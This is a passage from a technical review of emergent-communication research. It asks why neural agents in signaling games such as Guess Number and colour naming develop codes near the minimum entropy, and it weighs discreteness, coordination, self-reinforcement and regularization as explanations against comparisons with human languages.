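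This is the least reassuring of the three controls. The number of possible messages grows very fast with length, and 1,024 symbols already give more than a million two-symbol messages. People also speak in sequences of words, so the tight fit to the minimum comes from the version of the game that is less like human language.

### What the design could hide

Selecting only successful runs removes codes below the task minimum by definition, apart from the small tolerance for errors. It could also remove some codes above the minimum. If two networks find it harder to coordinate on a wasteful code, runs heading towards one will fail more often, and the remaining codes will look economical because the others are missing. This possibility is most serious for REINFORCE, where about four runs in five failed, and least serious for Image Classification, where about one in five did.

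Kharitonov and colleagues offer some evidence against a selection effect. For each version of Guess Number in which the receiver lacked some information, they randomly picked one successful and one failed run with Gumbel-Softmax, and did the same with the hybrid method. The failed run's code sometimes had higher entropy than the successful one's and sometimes lower, with no systematic pattern. Entropy also fell during some runs without any loss of accuracy, which selection alone could not produce. However, they compared only one pair of runs per version and method, and no pair used REINFORCE alone, the method with the most failures.

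According to *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, learned codes often do not arise, and often degenerate when they do. The result is therefore best read as conditional: if agents learn to solve such a task, their code is likely to be near the minimum entropy. It doesn't imply that networks trained to communicate will usually develop an economical code.

Guess Number draws its numbers uniformly, which makes the minimum entropy easy to calculate. But with uniform inputs, a successful code has the lowest possible entropy exactly when it uses the fewest possible symbols, so the experiment can't show whether agents reduce entropy or only the number of symbols.

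When inputs are uneven, sending only the bits the receiver lacks can use more entropy than the task requires. Suppose the sender has two bits, and the receiver has the second and needs the first. Each bit is 0 half the time, but the two bits agree nine times out of ten. The sender could transmit the first bit, which takes two equally frequent symbols and has an entropy of 1 bit. Or it could transmit whether the bits agree. That also takes two symbols, but one is nine times as frequent as the other, so the entropy is 0.47 bits, the minimum for the task. No control in the study varied how often each input occurred, so it doesn't show whether agents would find the lower-entropy code. This matters for the comparison with people, who mention some relatives and colors much more often than others.

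The researchers measured the entropy of the greedy code, but agents trained with Gumbel-Softmax exchange blends of symbols, which can carry more information than a single symbol. These agents might therefore have learned with the help of a richer channel than the one the researchers measured. However, the researchers also used greedy selection to measure accuracy, so the simple code does solve the task. Entropy was also close to the minimum with REINFORCE and the hybrid, which pass on single symbols throughout training.

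Greedy selection makes the comparison with human languages less direct. Zaslavsky and colleagues' complexity measure accounts for variation in the words speakers use for a color. The closest counterpart for agents would be I(X;M) for a sender that samples its messages, which can differ from the entropy of its greedy code.

A related limitation is that training stopped once a run passed the accuracy threshold, so the measured codes come from agents that had only just learned the task. With further training, the codes might have become simpler or more complex.

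### Games where a richer code pays

Later experiments have mostly used games with no clear minimum entropy, often because additional distinctions keep improving performance. For example, *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) used a navigation game to study vocabulary. The receiver must get from a random point in a circle to the center, guided only by a sender that knows the receiver's position and sends one of 64 symbols before each step. Three directions are enough to reach any point, and three equally frequent symbols have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The lowest entropy the agents reached was 2 bits, equivalent to four equally frequent symbols, and it could be much higher depending on the training settings.

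Boldt and Mortensen had no explanation for the missing three-word codes. The reward may explain their absence, since the agents earned more when a step led more directly to the goal. If the words stand for evenly spaced directions, a step takes an agent towards the goal by about 83 percent of its length on average with three words and 90 percent with four, so the fourth word would increase the reward.

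Boldt and Mortensen went on to train agents in four games with vocabularies of 8 to 256 symbols, in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (2022). The rank correlation between vocabulary size and entropy was 0.93 in a reconstruction game, where the sender described a number between −1 and 1, but only 0.15 in a referential game with 32 classes of object. This qualifies the finding that vocabulary size makes little difference, which probably holds when there is a fixed set of answers to distinguish and enough symbols to do so. When the answer is a continuous quantity, every extra symbol allows more precision, and no finite code solves the task completely. Boldt and Mortensen warn against assuming that results from one game will hold in another.

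In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained agents on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender described a photograph with one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to pick it out of 128 photographs. On about 50,000 test photographs, the agents used 2,042 of the symbols, and the most common one stood for only 135 photographs. These figures put the code's entropy between 8.5 and 11 bits.

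The receiver chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time. In principle, about 300 equally frequent symbols, or 8.2 bits, would be enough for that accuracy if both agents sorted photographs in the same way and the receiver guessed whenever several candidates matched. Networks that learn to see from scratch will not agree that well, and a finer vocabulary may compensate for some of their disagreements. So the code has more entropy than an ideal pair would need, but the minimum for these networks is unknown. Offering more symbols did not lead the agents to use more, though. They used 2,573 when Dessì and colleagues offered 3,072, and 2,461 when offered 4,096.

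*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* includes another large set of runs, 411 referential games with randomly chosen settings. More accurate agents tended to have codes with higher entropy (r = 0.57), as one would expect if entropy rises with what the agents manage to communicate. In the main text, the paper describes its results as consistent with entropy minimization, but in an appendix it declines to call the relation between accuracy and entropy "any strict sort of entropy minimization." The study measured the entropy of single symbols, not whole messages, and the two can be very different. A code with two equally frequent symbols has 1 bit per symbol, but its 40-symbol messages could carry up to 40 bits. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about message entropy.

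### Codes well above or below the minimum

*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) provides a clearer counterexample. In its basic game, both agents saw the same pictures of colored shapes, and the sender had to tell the receiver which of them were targets. The targets were copies of a single picture showing one of 30 combinations of color and shape, such as a red triangle. Messages had up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 14. The receiver was 97 percent accurate, but messages for the same combination varied widely, with an average entropy of 7.3 given the combination. A code that only named the combination would need at most 4.9 bits in total, and the task may have required even less.

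Mu and Goodman attribute such codes to agents exploiting obscure patterns in individual pictures. When they gave the two agents different pictures of the same concept, so that details of a particular picture didn't help, the figure fell to 2.4. Accuracy also fell, to 88 percent, although this game included more complicated concepts. In this case, the agents' code became economical only when the task made irrelevant details useless, rather than just unnecessary.

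In *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, Zhang (2024) reports more moderate excess. Zhang calculated the smallest number of symbols that could single out a target among 63 distractors, and built one dataset where this minimum was two and another where it was three. With messages limited to two symbols, accuracy was about 25 percent below the best result on the first dataset and about 50 percent below it on the second, so the agents used longer messages when the task required them. But allowing more symbols than the minimum usually helped too, and Zhang infers that agents tend to provide more information than necessary.

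That inference is doubtful, because the calculation uses the distractors but the sender sees only the target. If a red triangle appears among blue triangles and red squares, "red triangle" is enough. A sender that doesn't know the distractors can't tell which two features will suffice, so it has good reason to mention other features too. The minimum for such a sender is higher than Zhang's.

Codes can also end up below the minimum. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), agents based on large language models developed signals for eight objects by repeatedly playing a signaling game. Identifying all eight takes 3 bits if they are equally likely. Most senders used six or fewer messages, which allows at most 2.5 bits if each object always gets the same message. The receivers did almost as well as the best possible fixed interpretation of those messages, so most of the errors came from the senders'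 ambiguity. The accuracy threshold in Kharitonov and colleagues' study would have excluded such codes, but measuring entropy alone might have made them look the most economical.

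## Why does the code shrink when nothing rewards simplicity?

Once two agents can solve their task, the loss is the same for an economical code and a wasteful one. The low entropy in Guess Number and Image Classification must therefore come from the way the agents learn. There are four main possible explanations. A discrete channel may make extra information hard to send. Each additional symbol may be a burden because both agents have to learn it. Agents may tend to reuse symbols they already use, whatever those symbols mean. The entropy regularization that researchers add to some training methods may limit how much a sender can convey.

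### Entropy during training

Kharitonov and colleagues tracked the entropy of the greedy code at each epoch in the same pairs of successful and failed Guess Number runs that bear on selection. The untrained sender's entropy was usually below the task minimum and rose during training. It started above the minimum in only one version per training method, and in those versions it generally fell towards the minimum.

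So in most of these runs the code grew rather than shrank, and stopped growing near the minimum. This suggests that a code can end up near the minimum without any pressure towards simplicity. An untrained network tends to give similar inputs the same top symbol, so its greedy code uses few symbols. Training then adds symbols only as long as they reduce the loss, and the researchers stopped training when accuracy passed 99 percent.

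That can't explain the runs in which entropy fell. Kharitonov and colleagues point to one where it dropped between roughly the 5th and 30th epochs while accuracy held steady or improved. But that was one of the failed runs, and few other runs in the plots started with high entropy. A cleaner test would start with senders that already have a separate symbol for each of the 256 numbers, and continue training long after the agents succeed.

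### Discreteness

Kharitonov and colleagues varied the Gumbel-Softmax temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 in Guess Number and from 0.5 to 2 in Image Classification. In both games, lower temperatures consistently produced codes with lower entropy, although every sender used single symbols at test time. The researchers infer that information is inherently hard to encode in discrete form, so agents send only what they must. They suggest the same difficulty may explain why human vocabularies are economical.

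In principle, a low temperature destroys no information. If aᵢ is a symbol's total after the random noise is added, the ratio of two symbols' weights in the blend is

yᵢ / yⱼ = exp((aᵢ − aⱼ)/τ).

Low temperatures make differences between totals harder for a network to learn to read, although a receiver that knew τ could recover them exactly at any temperature. The receiver's first layer multiplies each symbol's weight by parameters it has learned for that symbol and adds up the results. In the earlier example with three symbols, all of them noticeably affect this sum at τ = 1, but only the first does at τ = 0.1.

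The weights also determine how fast the receiver learns, because the gradient that reaches a symbol's parameters is proportional to that symbol's weight in the blend. At τ = 1, the receiver learns something about all three symbols from a single example, but at τ = 0.1 it learns about only one. A low temperature therefore makes each additional symbol slower to learn, and this slower learning could explain the temperature results as easily as a limit on how much the channel can carry.

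*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compared discrete symbols with continuous vectors of the same total size as messages between four agents communicating about collisions. Accuracy was similar, but the learned representations collapsed into a degenerate solution in 5 of 20 continuous runs and in none of the 20 discrete runs, a difference that chance would produce about one time in twenty. This suggests that the type of channel affects training. The comparison did not include message entropy, so it does not show whether the channel shrinks codes.

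### Coordination

Suppose the receiver in Guess Number lacks one bit. The smallest code that works has two symbols, and the receiver sees each in half of the examples. A code with a separate symbol for every number has 256, and the receiver sees each one 128 times less often. Single symbols have no parts in common, so what the receiver learns about one helps little with another. The sender also has to keep its choices stable while the receiver learns, since changing the symbol for a number undoes what the receiver has learned about it.

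Kharitonov and colleagues interpret their training curves as showing that the sender tends to discover new messages, which raises entropy, but that a larger code is harder for the two agents to keep coordinated. In their view, these effects balance near the minimum entropy.

This would also explain why the fit was looser when messages had several symbols. A receiver that has learned what individual symbols contribute can partly interpret a new combination, so an extra message is easier to learn than an extra symbol. It also makes sense that entropy stayed high when the receiver already had all eight bits, because if it ignores the messages, there is nothing to coordinate. Another sign is that, in an image game with shuffled labels, an extra layer helped low-temperature agents memorize the labels only if it came before the channel.

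The failed runs fit less well with the idea that large codes are harder to coordinate. If that idea is right, failed runs should tend to have higher entropy than successful ones, but the few pairs that Kharitonov and colleagues plotted showed no such pattern. Many runs may also fail for the opposite reason, because the sender never tries enough symbols.

### Self-reinforcement

Boldt and Mortensen proposed a model, FiLex, that adapts the Chinese restaurant process and involves neither meaning nor coordination. In the Chinese restaurant process, each new customer picks a table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, so popular tables become more popular. In FiLex the tables are words, and their number is fixed because agents have a fixed vocabulary.

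The model has S words, each with a starting weight of 1/S. In every round it draws B words at random, with probabilities proportional to the current weights, and then raises the weights of the words drawn:

w⁽¹⁾ = (1/S, …, 1/S)

x⁽ⁿ⁾ ~ Multinomial(B, w⁽ⁿ⁾ / Σᵢ wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾)

w⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = w⁽ⁿ⁾ + α x⁽ⁿ⁾ / B.

Here x⁽ⁿ⁾ counts how often each word came up in round n, and α is the total weight added per round. (Boldt and Mortensen write β for the number of draws B.) After N rounds, dividing the weights by their sum gives the word frequencies, which determine the entropy.

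With 64 words, one draw per round and α = 1, the first draw raises the drawn word's probability from 1.6 to 51 percent. In the long run, the entropy averages about 1.4 bits, out of a possible 6. With α = 0.01, the first draw raises the word's probability only to 2.5 percent, and the long-run average is about 5.6 bits. Drawing more words per round also keeps entropy up, because it spreads the added weight over more words.

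Boldt and Mortensen matched N to the number of training steps, S to the vocabulary size and α to the learning rate. They matched B to both the buffer size, which is how much experience agents collect before each update, and the Gumbel-Softmax temperature, since both make updates smoother. FiLex then predicts whether raising each setting will raise or lower entropy.

They tested the predictions in four games, training small networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Three were the reconstruction, referential and navigation games described earlier. In the fourth, NoDyn, the sender saw the same positions as in the navigation game, but the agents received a reward of 1 whatever they did. For each setting and game, they trained agents at 600 values of the setting. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the setting and the entropy of the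 final code.

| Setting | FiLex | NoDyn | Reconstruction | Referential | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | −0.87 | −0.74 | −0.35 | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| Training steps | −0.53 | −0.81 | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Vocabulary size | +0.67 | +0.12 | +0.93 | +0.15 | +0.36 |
| Buffer size | +0.93 | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Temperature | +0.93 | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.68 |

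All 20 correlations have the sign that FiLex predicts. Counting correlations weaker than 0.2 as misses leaves 15 correct predictions out of 20. If each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, a score that high would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

That comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the model. FiLex makes five predictions, and the four games test them with much the same networks, so the 20 results are not independent. If each prediction were a coin toss, all five would be right one time in 32. Boldt and Mortensen also acknowledge that they developed the hypothesis and the experiments somewhat iteratively, and that the choice of range can determine whether a correlation is positive or negative. In the reconstruction game, for example, entropy first fell with training and then rose, perhaps because the agents were learning new and useful words. But they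 ran the temperature experiment after designing the model, so that result is closer to a real prediction.

NoDyn is the most informative of the four games because nothing the agents said could affect their reward, yet entropy fell with training as reliably as in the navigation game. Agents therefore don't need to communicate for their vocabulary to shrink. Lower temperatures also reduced entropy in NoDyn. Difficulty in sending surplus information can't explain this, because the agents had no use for any information.

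This looks inconsistent with Guess Number, where entropy stayed high when the receiver could ignore the messages. The training methods probably account for the difference. REINFORCE strengthens a symbol only when the loss is below its running average, so the updates fade once the receiver solves the task unaided. With Gumbel-Softmax, the gradient reaches the sender through the receiver, and a receiver that ignores the messages passes almost none of it back. The Guess Number runs also ended once accuracy was high enough, while NoDyn training continued for a set number of steps. PPO does subtract a predicted reward from the actual one, but in Boldt and Mortensen's design the part of the network that predicts the reward reads the messages, so its updates can keep changing the sender. Self-reinforcement thus seems to depend on the training procedure rather than on repeated use alone.

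FiLex also doesn't model a task, so it can't explain why entropy in Guess Number rises by about one bit for each bit the receiver lacks. Boldt and Mortensen saw this limitation in their first study, where the entropy of the navigation code never fell below 2 bits, although FiLex allows it to approach zero. Self-reinforcement could push entropy down, but the task must set the lower limit.

### Entropy regularization

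Entropy regularization rewards a high H(M|X), the sender's randomness for each input. With a vocabulary of V symbols, H(M) can't exceed log₂ V, so

I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X) ≤ log₂ V − H(M|X).

Every bit of randomness that the sender adds lowers the ceiling on the information it can convey by one bit.

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, use the same ceiling as a deliberate penalty on complexity. They start from a general result. For any fixed distribution r over symbols,

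I(X;M) ≤ average over x of D[q(m|x)‖r(m)],

where q(m|x) is the probability that the sender uses symbol m for input x. The right side exceeds the left by D[q(m)‖r(m)], which is never negative. In one version of their method, r is uniform. Each symbol then has r(m) = 1/V, and the right side becomes log₂ V − H(M|X). Penalizing this bound and rewarding the sender's randomness are therefore the same thing, apart from a constant.

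The regularized objective therefore favors the coin-tossing sender from the three-bit game over a sender with a separate symbol for each number. The coin-tossing sender conveys only the minimum the task requires and earns a reward for its one bit of randomness, whereas the other conveys 3 bits and earns nothing extra.

A successful sender must convey at least H(L|Y), the minimum the task requires, so its randomness can't exceed log₂ V − H(L|Y), and it can reach that limit only by conveying exactly the minimum. Strictly, then, only the Gumbel-Softmax runs, which had no regularization term, had an objective that didn't reward simplicity. In the REINFORCE and hybrid runs, the regularization term slightly rewarded conveying less.

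Kharitonov and colleagues describe the term as working against the effect they observed, because it maximizes the entropy of the sender's output. However, the ceiling applies to the information in the messages that the sender samples during training, while they measured the entropy of the greedy code. For the coin-tossing sender, that entropy depends on which of two synonyms is slightly ahead for each number. The greedy code has 2 bits if the same synonym leads for both numbers in every pair that shares a message, 3 bits if different synonyms lead in every pair, and 2.5 bits on average if the preferences are random. Regularization can therefore reduce the information in the sampled messages and still leave synonyms that raise the entropy of the greedy code.

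The experiments are consistent with this, but they don't show that regularization shrank the codes. Kharitonov and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1 with REINFORCE and from 0.01 to 0.25 with the hybrid. With REINFORCE, greedy entropy tended to rise weakly with the coefficient but generally stayed close to the minimum. They found a similar weak tendency when messages had several symbols. Leftover synonyms would produce that pattern. The incentive to convey less is also slight at small coefficients. If the loss is measured in bits, a coefficient of 0.01 means each surplus bit is penalized at most a hundredth as much as a missing one. The ceiling also doesn't prevent the sender from conveying the whole number. With 1,024 symbols, a sender could convey all eight bits with up to 2 bits of randomness, the equivalent of choosing among four equally likely symbols for every input. The researchers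 report entropy only for the greedy code, so we don't know how much the sampled messages conveyed.

The same calculation shows why strong regularization is harmful. At a coefficient above 1, the penalty for making messages less random exceeds the reduction in task loss from each bit conveyed, so the best sender ignores its input. Communication can also break down at lower values because an untrained receiver gains nothing from informative messages.

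In *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, Ueda and Taniguchi (2023) reach a related result by treating the sender and receiver as the encoder and decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, the encoder network turns an input into a code, and the decoder network reconstructs the input from that code. Training penalizes the encoder when its distribution over codes departs from a fixed reference distribution, called the prior. Ueda and Taniguchi prove that if the prior is uniform over messages, the gradient of the VAE objective equals the gradient of the ordinary game's objective plus the gradient of H(M|X), the entropy of messages given the input.

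Ueda and Taniguchi note that the usual regularizer differs slightly from the entropy term in a VAE because it averages the randomness of individual symbols over the length of the message, though the difference disappears for single-symbol messages. Like Kharitonov and colleagues, they describe the entropy term mainly as a way to make the sender explore. But in a VAE the term comes from the penalty on departing from the prior, and with a uniform prior that penalty is exactly the upper bound on I(X;M) that Tucker and colleagues use. Ueda and Taniguchi also start with a very low weight on this penalty and raise it gradually to 1, to keep the sender's messages from losing their connection to the input.

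A strong enough penalty on complexity does shrink codes. In a navigation task, Tucker and colleagues trained a sender to tell a receiver where a target was, then gradually raised the complexity penalty over another 10,000 episodes. The agents divided the space into larger and larger regions, each with its own symbol. However, the training objective also included a small separate penalty on message entropy, so the complexity penalty was not the only pressure towards fewer symbols. Adding the entropy penalty makes sense, since the complexity penalty alone gives a sender no reason to drop synonyms.

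### Which explanations do the data separate?

Four observations bear on the choice. The table shows what each explanation predicts about them, with entropy measured on the greedy code.

| Explanation | Entropy rises with temperature | Entropy falls when messages don't matter | Entropy follows the task minimum | Entropy is low without regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
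| Coordination | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-reinforcement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regularization | No prediction | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Observed | Yes | In NoDyn, but not in Guess Number | Yes | Yes |

The last column rules out regularization as the general cause, because Gumbel-Softmax produced low entropy without it. The third column shows that self-reinforcement alone is not enough. Kharitonov and colleagues use the result in the first column to argue for discreteness, but three of the four explanations predict it. That result held in both of their games and in all four of Boldt and Mortensen's, and Chaabouni and colleagues saw a similar relation in a color-naming game.

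No column separates the effect of discreteness from that of coordination. The two may be one process, in which a discrete channel forces agents to learn symbols one at a time. The straight-through variant of Gumbel-Softmax could help test this, because it gives the receiver a single symbol at every temperature while the temperature still affects the sender's gradient. If entropy still rose with temperature, blended messages couldn't be the reason.

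Uneven inputs would be another test. In the earlier example with two bits that usually agree, both codes use two symbols, but the one that transmits whether the bits agree has lower entropy. If the difficulty lies in learning each symbol, agents have no reason to prefer that code. Self-reinforcement would favor it, because that code uses one symbol most of the time.

### Has anyone tested discreteness on people?

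Kharitonov and colleagues proposed giving people either a new continuous or a new discrete way of signaling and comparing how they do. They expected the discrete codes to be more general and more robust. No one seems to have run this experiment, although several studies come close.

In *Discrete and systematic communication in a continuous signal-meaning space* (Chen, Hofer and colleagues, 2025), 25 pairs of people communicated about colors with an on-screen slide whistle whose pitch they could vary continuously. Each person first learned the same five whistles for five colors, and then the pairs had to communicate 40 colors. Their whistles came to form distinct clusters, and similar colors tended to get similar whistles, but only the use of similar whistles for similar colors robustly predicted success. People can thus develop discrete signals on a continuous channel, though some of the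 clustering may come from reusing the five whistles they had learned. More importantly, every pair used the same continuous whistle, so the experiment can't show whether a discrete channel would have led to a simpler code.

*Conventionalisation and discrimination as competing pressures on continuous speech-like signals* reports an experiment in which people created continuous sounds either for themselves or for a partner. It found no evidence that the signals became simpler through interaction. This would be expected if economy depends on discreteness, but the study offers other explanations, including that people had to tell apart a growing set of meanings. The experiment also measured how simple the sounds were, not how many bits they carried about a meaning.

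Discreteness may itself result from learning, in which case the explanation can't start with it. Lieck, Wall and Rohrmeier (2021), in *Discretisation and Continuity*, simulated two agents that learned to communicate continuous meanings with continuous signals, and discrete symbols emerged anyway. Experimenters give neural agents a discrete channel from the start, but no one gave one to the first people to speak. If people's words became discrete because discrete signals were easier to learn and coordinate on, the same pressure could have produced both discreteness and economical vocabularies.

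## Do agents make the same trade-off as people when they name colours?

No human language has a counterpart to Guess Number, so the game can't show whether agents and people economize in the same way. Colour naming allows a direct comparison, because researchers can give neural networks the same 330 chips that speakers named for the World Color Survey, as Chaabouni and colleagues did in 2021. Their agents' codes lay about as close to the information bottleneck curve as human languages do, and on much the same part of it. How much this reveals about people depends on why the codes ended up there and on how strongly the experiment relied on assumptions about human vision.

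### The game

In each round, the sender receives a chip's three CIELAB coordinates and sends one of 1,024 symbols. The receiver gets the symbol and two chips in random order, the target and a distractor, and must pick the target. The sender never sees the distractor. Since there are more symbols than chips, the sender could give every chip its own symbol. All chips were equally likely to be the target, though the results also held in a check with uneven frequencies.

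To control the difficulty, the researchers set the minimum distance between target and distractor to a percentile of the CIELAB distances between all pairs of chips. At the 50th percentile, for example, the distractor had to be at least the median distance from the target. Lower percentiles allowed closer distractors, which made the game harder. Agents failed to learn below the 20th percentile, and above the 80th there were no longer distractors far enough away. The researchers used seven settings from 20 to 80.

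These settings represent the needs of different communities. Chaabouni and colleagues reason that people in industrialized societies have to tell apart many goods that differ only in shade, while others can manage with coarser distinctions. They cite indirect evidence for this, including a finding that the Tsimané, a nonindustrialized society, use colour terms only to tell familiar artificial objects apart.

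The sender had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the receiver had a single layer of five. Both learned with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1 until their performance stopped improving, which took about six million rounds on average. (In Guess Number, training ended as soon as the agents passed the accuracy threshold.) The researchers ran 20 random starts per setting, 140 runs in total, and analyzed the 60 in which the agents succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

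### One plot for agents and languages

Placing a naming system on the plot requires the probability of each word for each chip. For most of the surveyed languages, these probabilities come from about 25 speakers. For the agents, Chaabouni and colleagues sampled 25 symbols per chip from the trained sender, so the sender's randomness counts in the same way as disagreement among speakers. Always choosing the sender's most probable symbol would hide that randomness, and they did this only to measure success in the game.

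They then calculated complexity, I(X;M), and accuracy, I(U;M), for each agent system and for 108 languages, leaving out two with very sparse data. They added English by reading its position off a published figure. They represented meanings with the same bell-shaped distributions as Zaslavsky and colleagues. The agents never receive these distributions, which are used only in the calculation.

The inefficiency score depends on the distance from a system's point on the plot to the nearest point on the curve, so it can't be used interchangeably with Zaslavsky and colleagues' gap, which is in bits of accuracy. Where the curve rises by about one bit of accuracy per bit of complexity, the shortest distance to it is about 70 percent of the vertical gap.

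### Where the systems fell

All the agents' systems lay near the curve, and their inefficiency was within the human range. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, compared with 8.4 bits for a system with a separate word for every chip. Like human languages, the agents' systems all corresponded to values of β between 1 and 1.14. When β is close to 1, a small change in it moves the best system a long way along the curve, so this narrow range of β covers just under a quarter of the possible complexity in bits.

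Games that required finer distinctions tended to produce more complex colour-naming systems (P = 0.004). The trend was gradual, and no two settings differed significantly. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, the agents' systems were mostly near the top of the human range of complexity, probably because the survey of human languages covers only nonindustrialized societies. The English system was more complex than any of the agents' systems.

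Selecting successful runs doesn't explain the efficiency. When the researchers dropped the minimum distance and chose distractors at random, no pair of agents reached 95 percent success, yet the systems were still highly efficient. Selection probably affects the lower end of the complexity range, since a code that conveys too little can't pass the threshold.

It may also help explain why no agents developed two-word systems, which are also absent from the survey. In the harder games, the receiver would have to guess too often with only two words. But when the researchers tried a game that two words were enough to solve perfectly, the agents still developed at least three. Chaabouni and colleagues say they have no explanation for this.

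### The cost of perfect play

Agents might use simple codes only because the task doesn't require more complex ones. In Guess Number, H(L|Y) gives the minimum information a code needs for the task, but in the colour game this minimum is usually too low. The receiver only has to learn which of two chips is the target, so H(L|Y) is at most 1 bit at every setting. Because the sender can't see the distractor, it usually has to send far more, as in Zhang's games.

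Chaabouni and colleagues therefore built other naming systems for comparison. They used fuzzy c-means, an algorithm that divides a space into a chosen number of overlapping clusters, and treated each cluster as a word. An ideal receiver picked whichever candidate was more likely to have prompted the word. They varied the number of clusters to look for the simplest system that never failed. The table compares this system with the most successful agents at each setting.

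| Minimum distance (percentile) | Success of best agents | Complexity of best agents (bits) | Complexity of simplest perfect clustering system (bits) | Difference in complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.5% | 2.50 | 5.39 | 2.89 |
| 30 | 97.0% | 2.28 | 4.34 | 2.06 |
| 40 | 95.8% | 2.23 | 4.01 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 98.8% | 2.68 | 3.75 | 1.07 |
| 60 | 97.0% | 2.17 | 3.44 | 1.27 |
| 70 | 97.6% | 2.30 | 3.39 | 1.09 |
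| 80 | 98.8% | 2.24 | 3.12 | 0.88 |

At the hardest setting, perfect play took 5.39 bits, equivalent to about 42 equally frequent words with sharp boundaries. The best agents used 2.50 bits, equivalent to fewer than six such words, and still succeeded 95.45 percent of the time. Gaining the last few percentage points of success therefore takes more than twice as many bits. If the receiver fails only when it has to guess between two chips that fit the word equally well, it has to guess in about 9 percent of rounds.

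The simplest perfect system this algorithm produced has a complexity of 5.39 bits, but an algorithm that aimed directly at simplicity might find a simpler one. Even so, the gap is large at every setting. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that a lack of pressure to communicate can't explain the low complexity, because the agents would have done better with more complex codes.

This is a different kind of economy from the one in Guess Number. There, the agents left out information that the receiver didn't need. Here they left out information that would have improved their results. Kharitonov and colleagues could not have observed such codes, because they analyzed only runs with accuracy above 99 percent. The agents also responded differently to the demands of the task. In Guess Number, entropy rose by about one bit for each bit the receiver lacked. In the color game, the simplest perfect system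 gained 2.27 bits between the easiest setting and the hardest, while the complexity of the best agents' codes stayed between 2.17 and 2.68 bits with no steady trend. (Each of those figures comes from a single run, however.)

A further comparison complicates the idea that the agents preferred simplicity. In the few cases where clustering systems succeeded about as often as the agents, the clustering systems were simpler on average. Chaabouni and colleagues mention this to show that the clustering algorithm doesn't naturally favor complex systems, but it also suggests that the agents used more bits than their level of success required, though fewer than perfect play would need. Difficulty in learning could explain both, if two networks struggle to agree on dozens of words and also make imperfect use of the few they have.

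People face a milder version of this trade-off because they can combine words. Someone who needs to distinguish two blues can say "the lighter one" without learning a new colour term, whereas the agents could send only one symbol per message. People can also usually see the alternatives. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), where agents learn from human colour-naming data, senders adapted their choice of name to the context if their training included it. A small vocabulary therefore limits people less than it limits these agents, and may persist in human language for different reasons.

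### Less discrete channels and larger senders

To find the source of the low complexity, Chaabouni and colleagues fixed the difficulty at the 50th percentile and varied the training method. They used REINFORCE, which is fully discrete, and Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10. Because the more discrete settings were harder to train, they ran REINFORCE 180 times and each Gumbel-Softmax setting 60 times.

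REINFORCE produced significantly simpler systems than Gumbel-Softmax, whose systems grew more complex as temperature rose, eventually exceeding the complexity of any attested human system. The same pattern appeared in Guess Number. In the color game, higher temperatures also made the systems less efficient, although the effect was clear only at a temperature of 10. An inefficient code uses bits on distinctions that do little to help a listener locate the color, for instance by using one word for two unrelated patches of the color chart. Above a temperature of 10, agents rarely succeeded at the game.

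Many of the more discrete runs failed, which the researchers attribute to a stronger pressure towards simplicity. If they are right, the failed codes were too simple to reach 95 percent, and leaving them out makes the effect of discreteness look smaller than it was.

Another problem with comparing REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax is that the REINFORCE runs included entropy regularization, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods. Chaabouni and colleagues measured complexity as I(X;M) with sampled symbols, and regularization lowers its maximum, so if anything it favored simpler codes. They write that regularization could favor more complex codes, which would make the low complexity more striking. Regularization can't explain the effect of temperature, since the Gumbel-Softmax runs didn't use it.

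In *AI names colors much as humans do* (2021), Facebook AI's summary for general readers, the researchers put the result more strongly. They write that the networks' colour language must use discrete symbols, rather than continuous sounds, to be an optimal solution, and wonder whether the same is true of human languages. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the researchers didn't compare any code made of continuous signals, such as whistles of varying pitch. Every system on the plot consists of discrete words, and only the messages during training varied.

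Chaabouni and colleagues also varied the size of the networks to test whether the codes were simple because the agents lacked the capacity for richer ones. The receiver's size made no significant difference. Larger senders developed simpler codes, but only when the channel was discrete. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain the low complexity. The researchers suggest that a discrete channel makes information hard to send, and that a more capable sender uses its extra power to communicate with fewer bits. This is plausible and would explain why size mattered only with a discrete channel. But the experiment doesn't show how larger senders arrive at simpler codes, so other effects of size on learning remain possible.

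### A reconstruction game with noise

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, had already reported that agents name colors about as efficiently as people do, using a quite different game. Their receiver gets only the word and must find the chip among all 330. The reward depends on how close the guess is:

reward = exp(−0.001 d²),

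where d is the distance in CIELAB between the guess and the target. A guess 10 units away earns 0.90, and one 26 units away earns about half the maximum. The vocabulary had 50 words, and both networks had one hidden layer of 20 units. Kharitonov and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Kågebäck and coworkers that added an explicit penalty on complexity to a color-naming game. The 2020 game has no such penalty.

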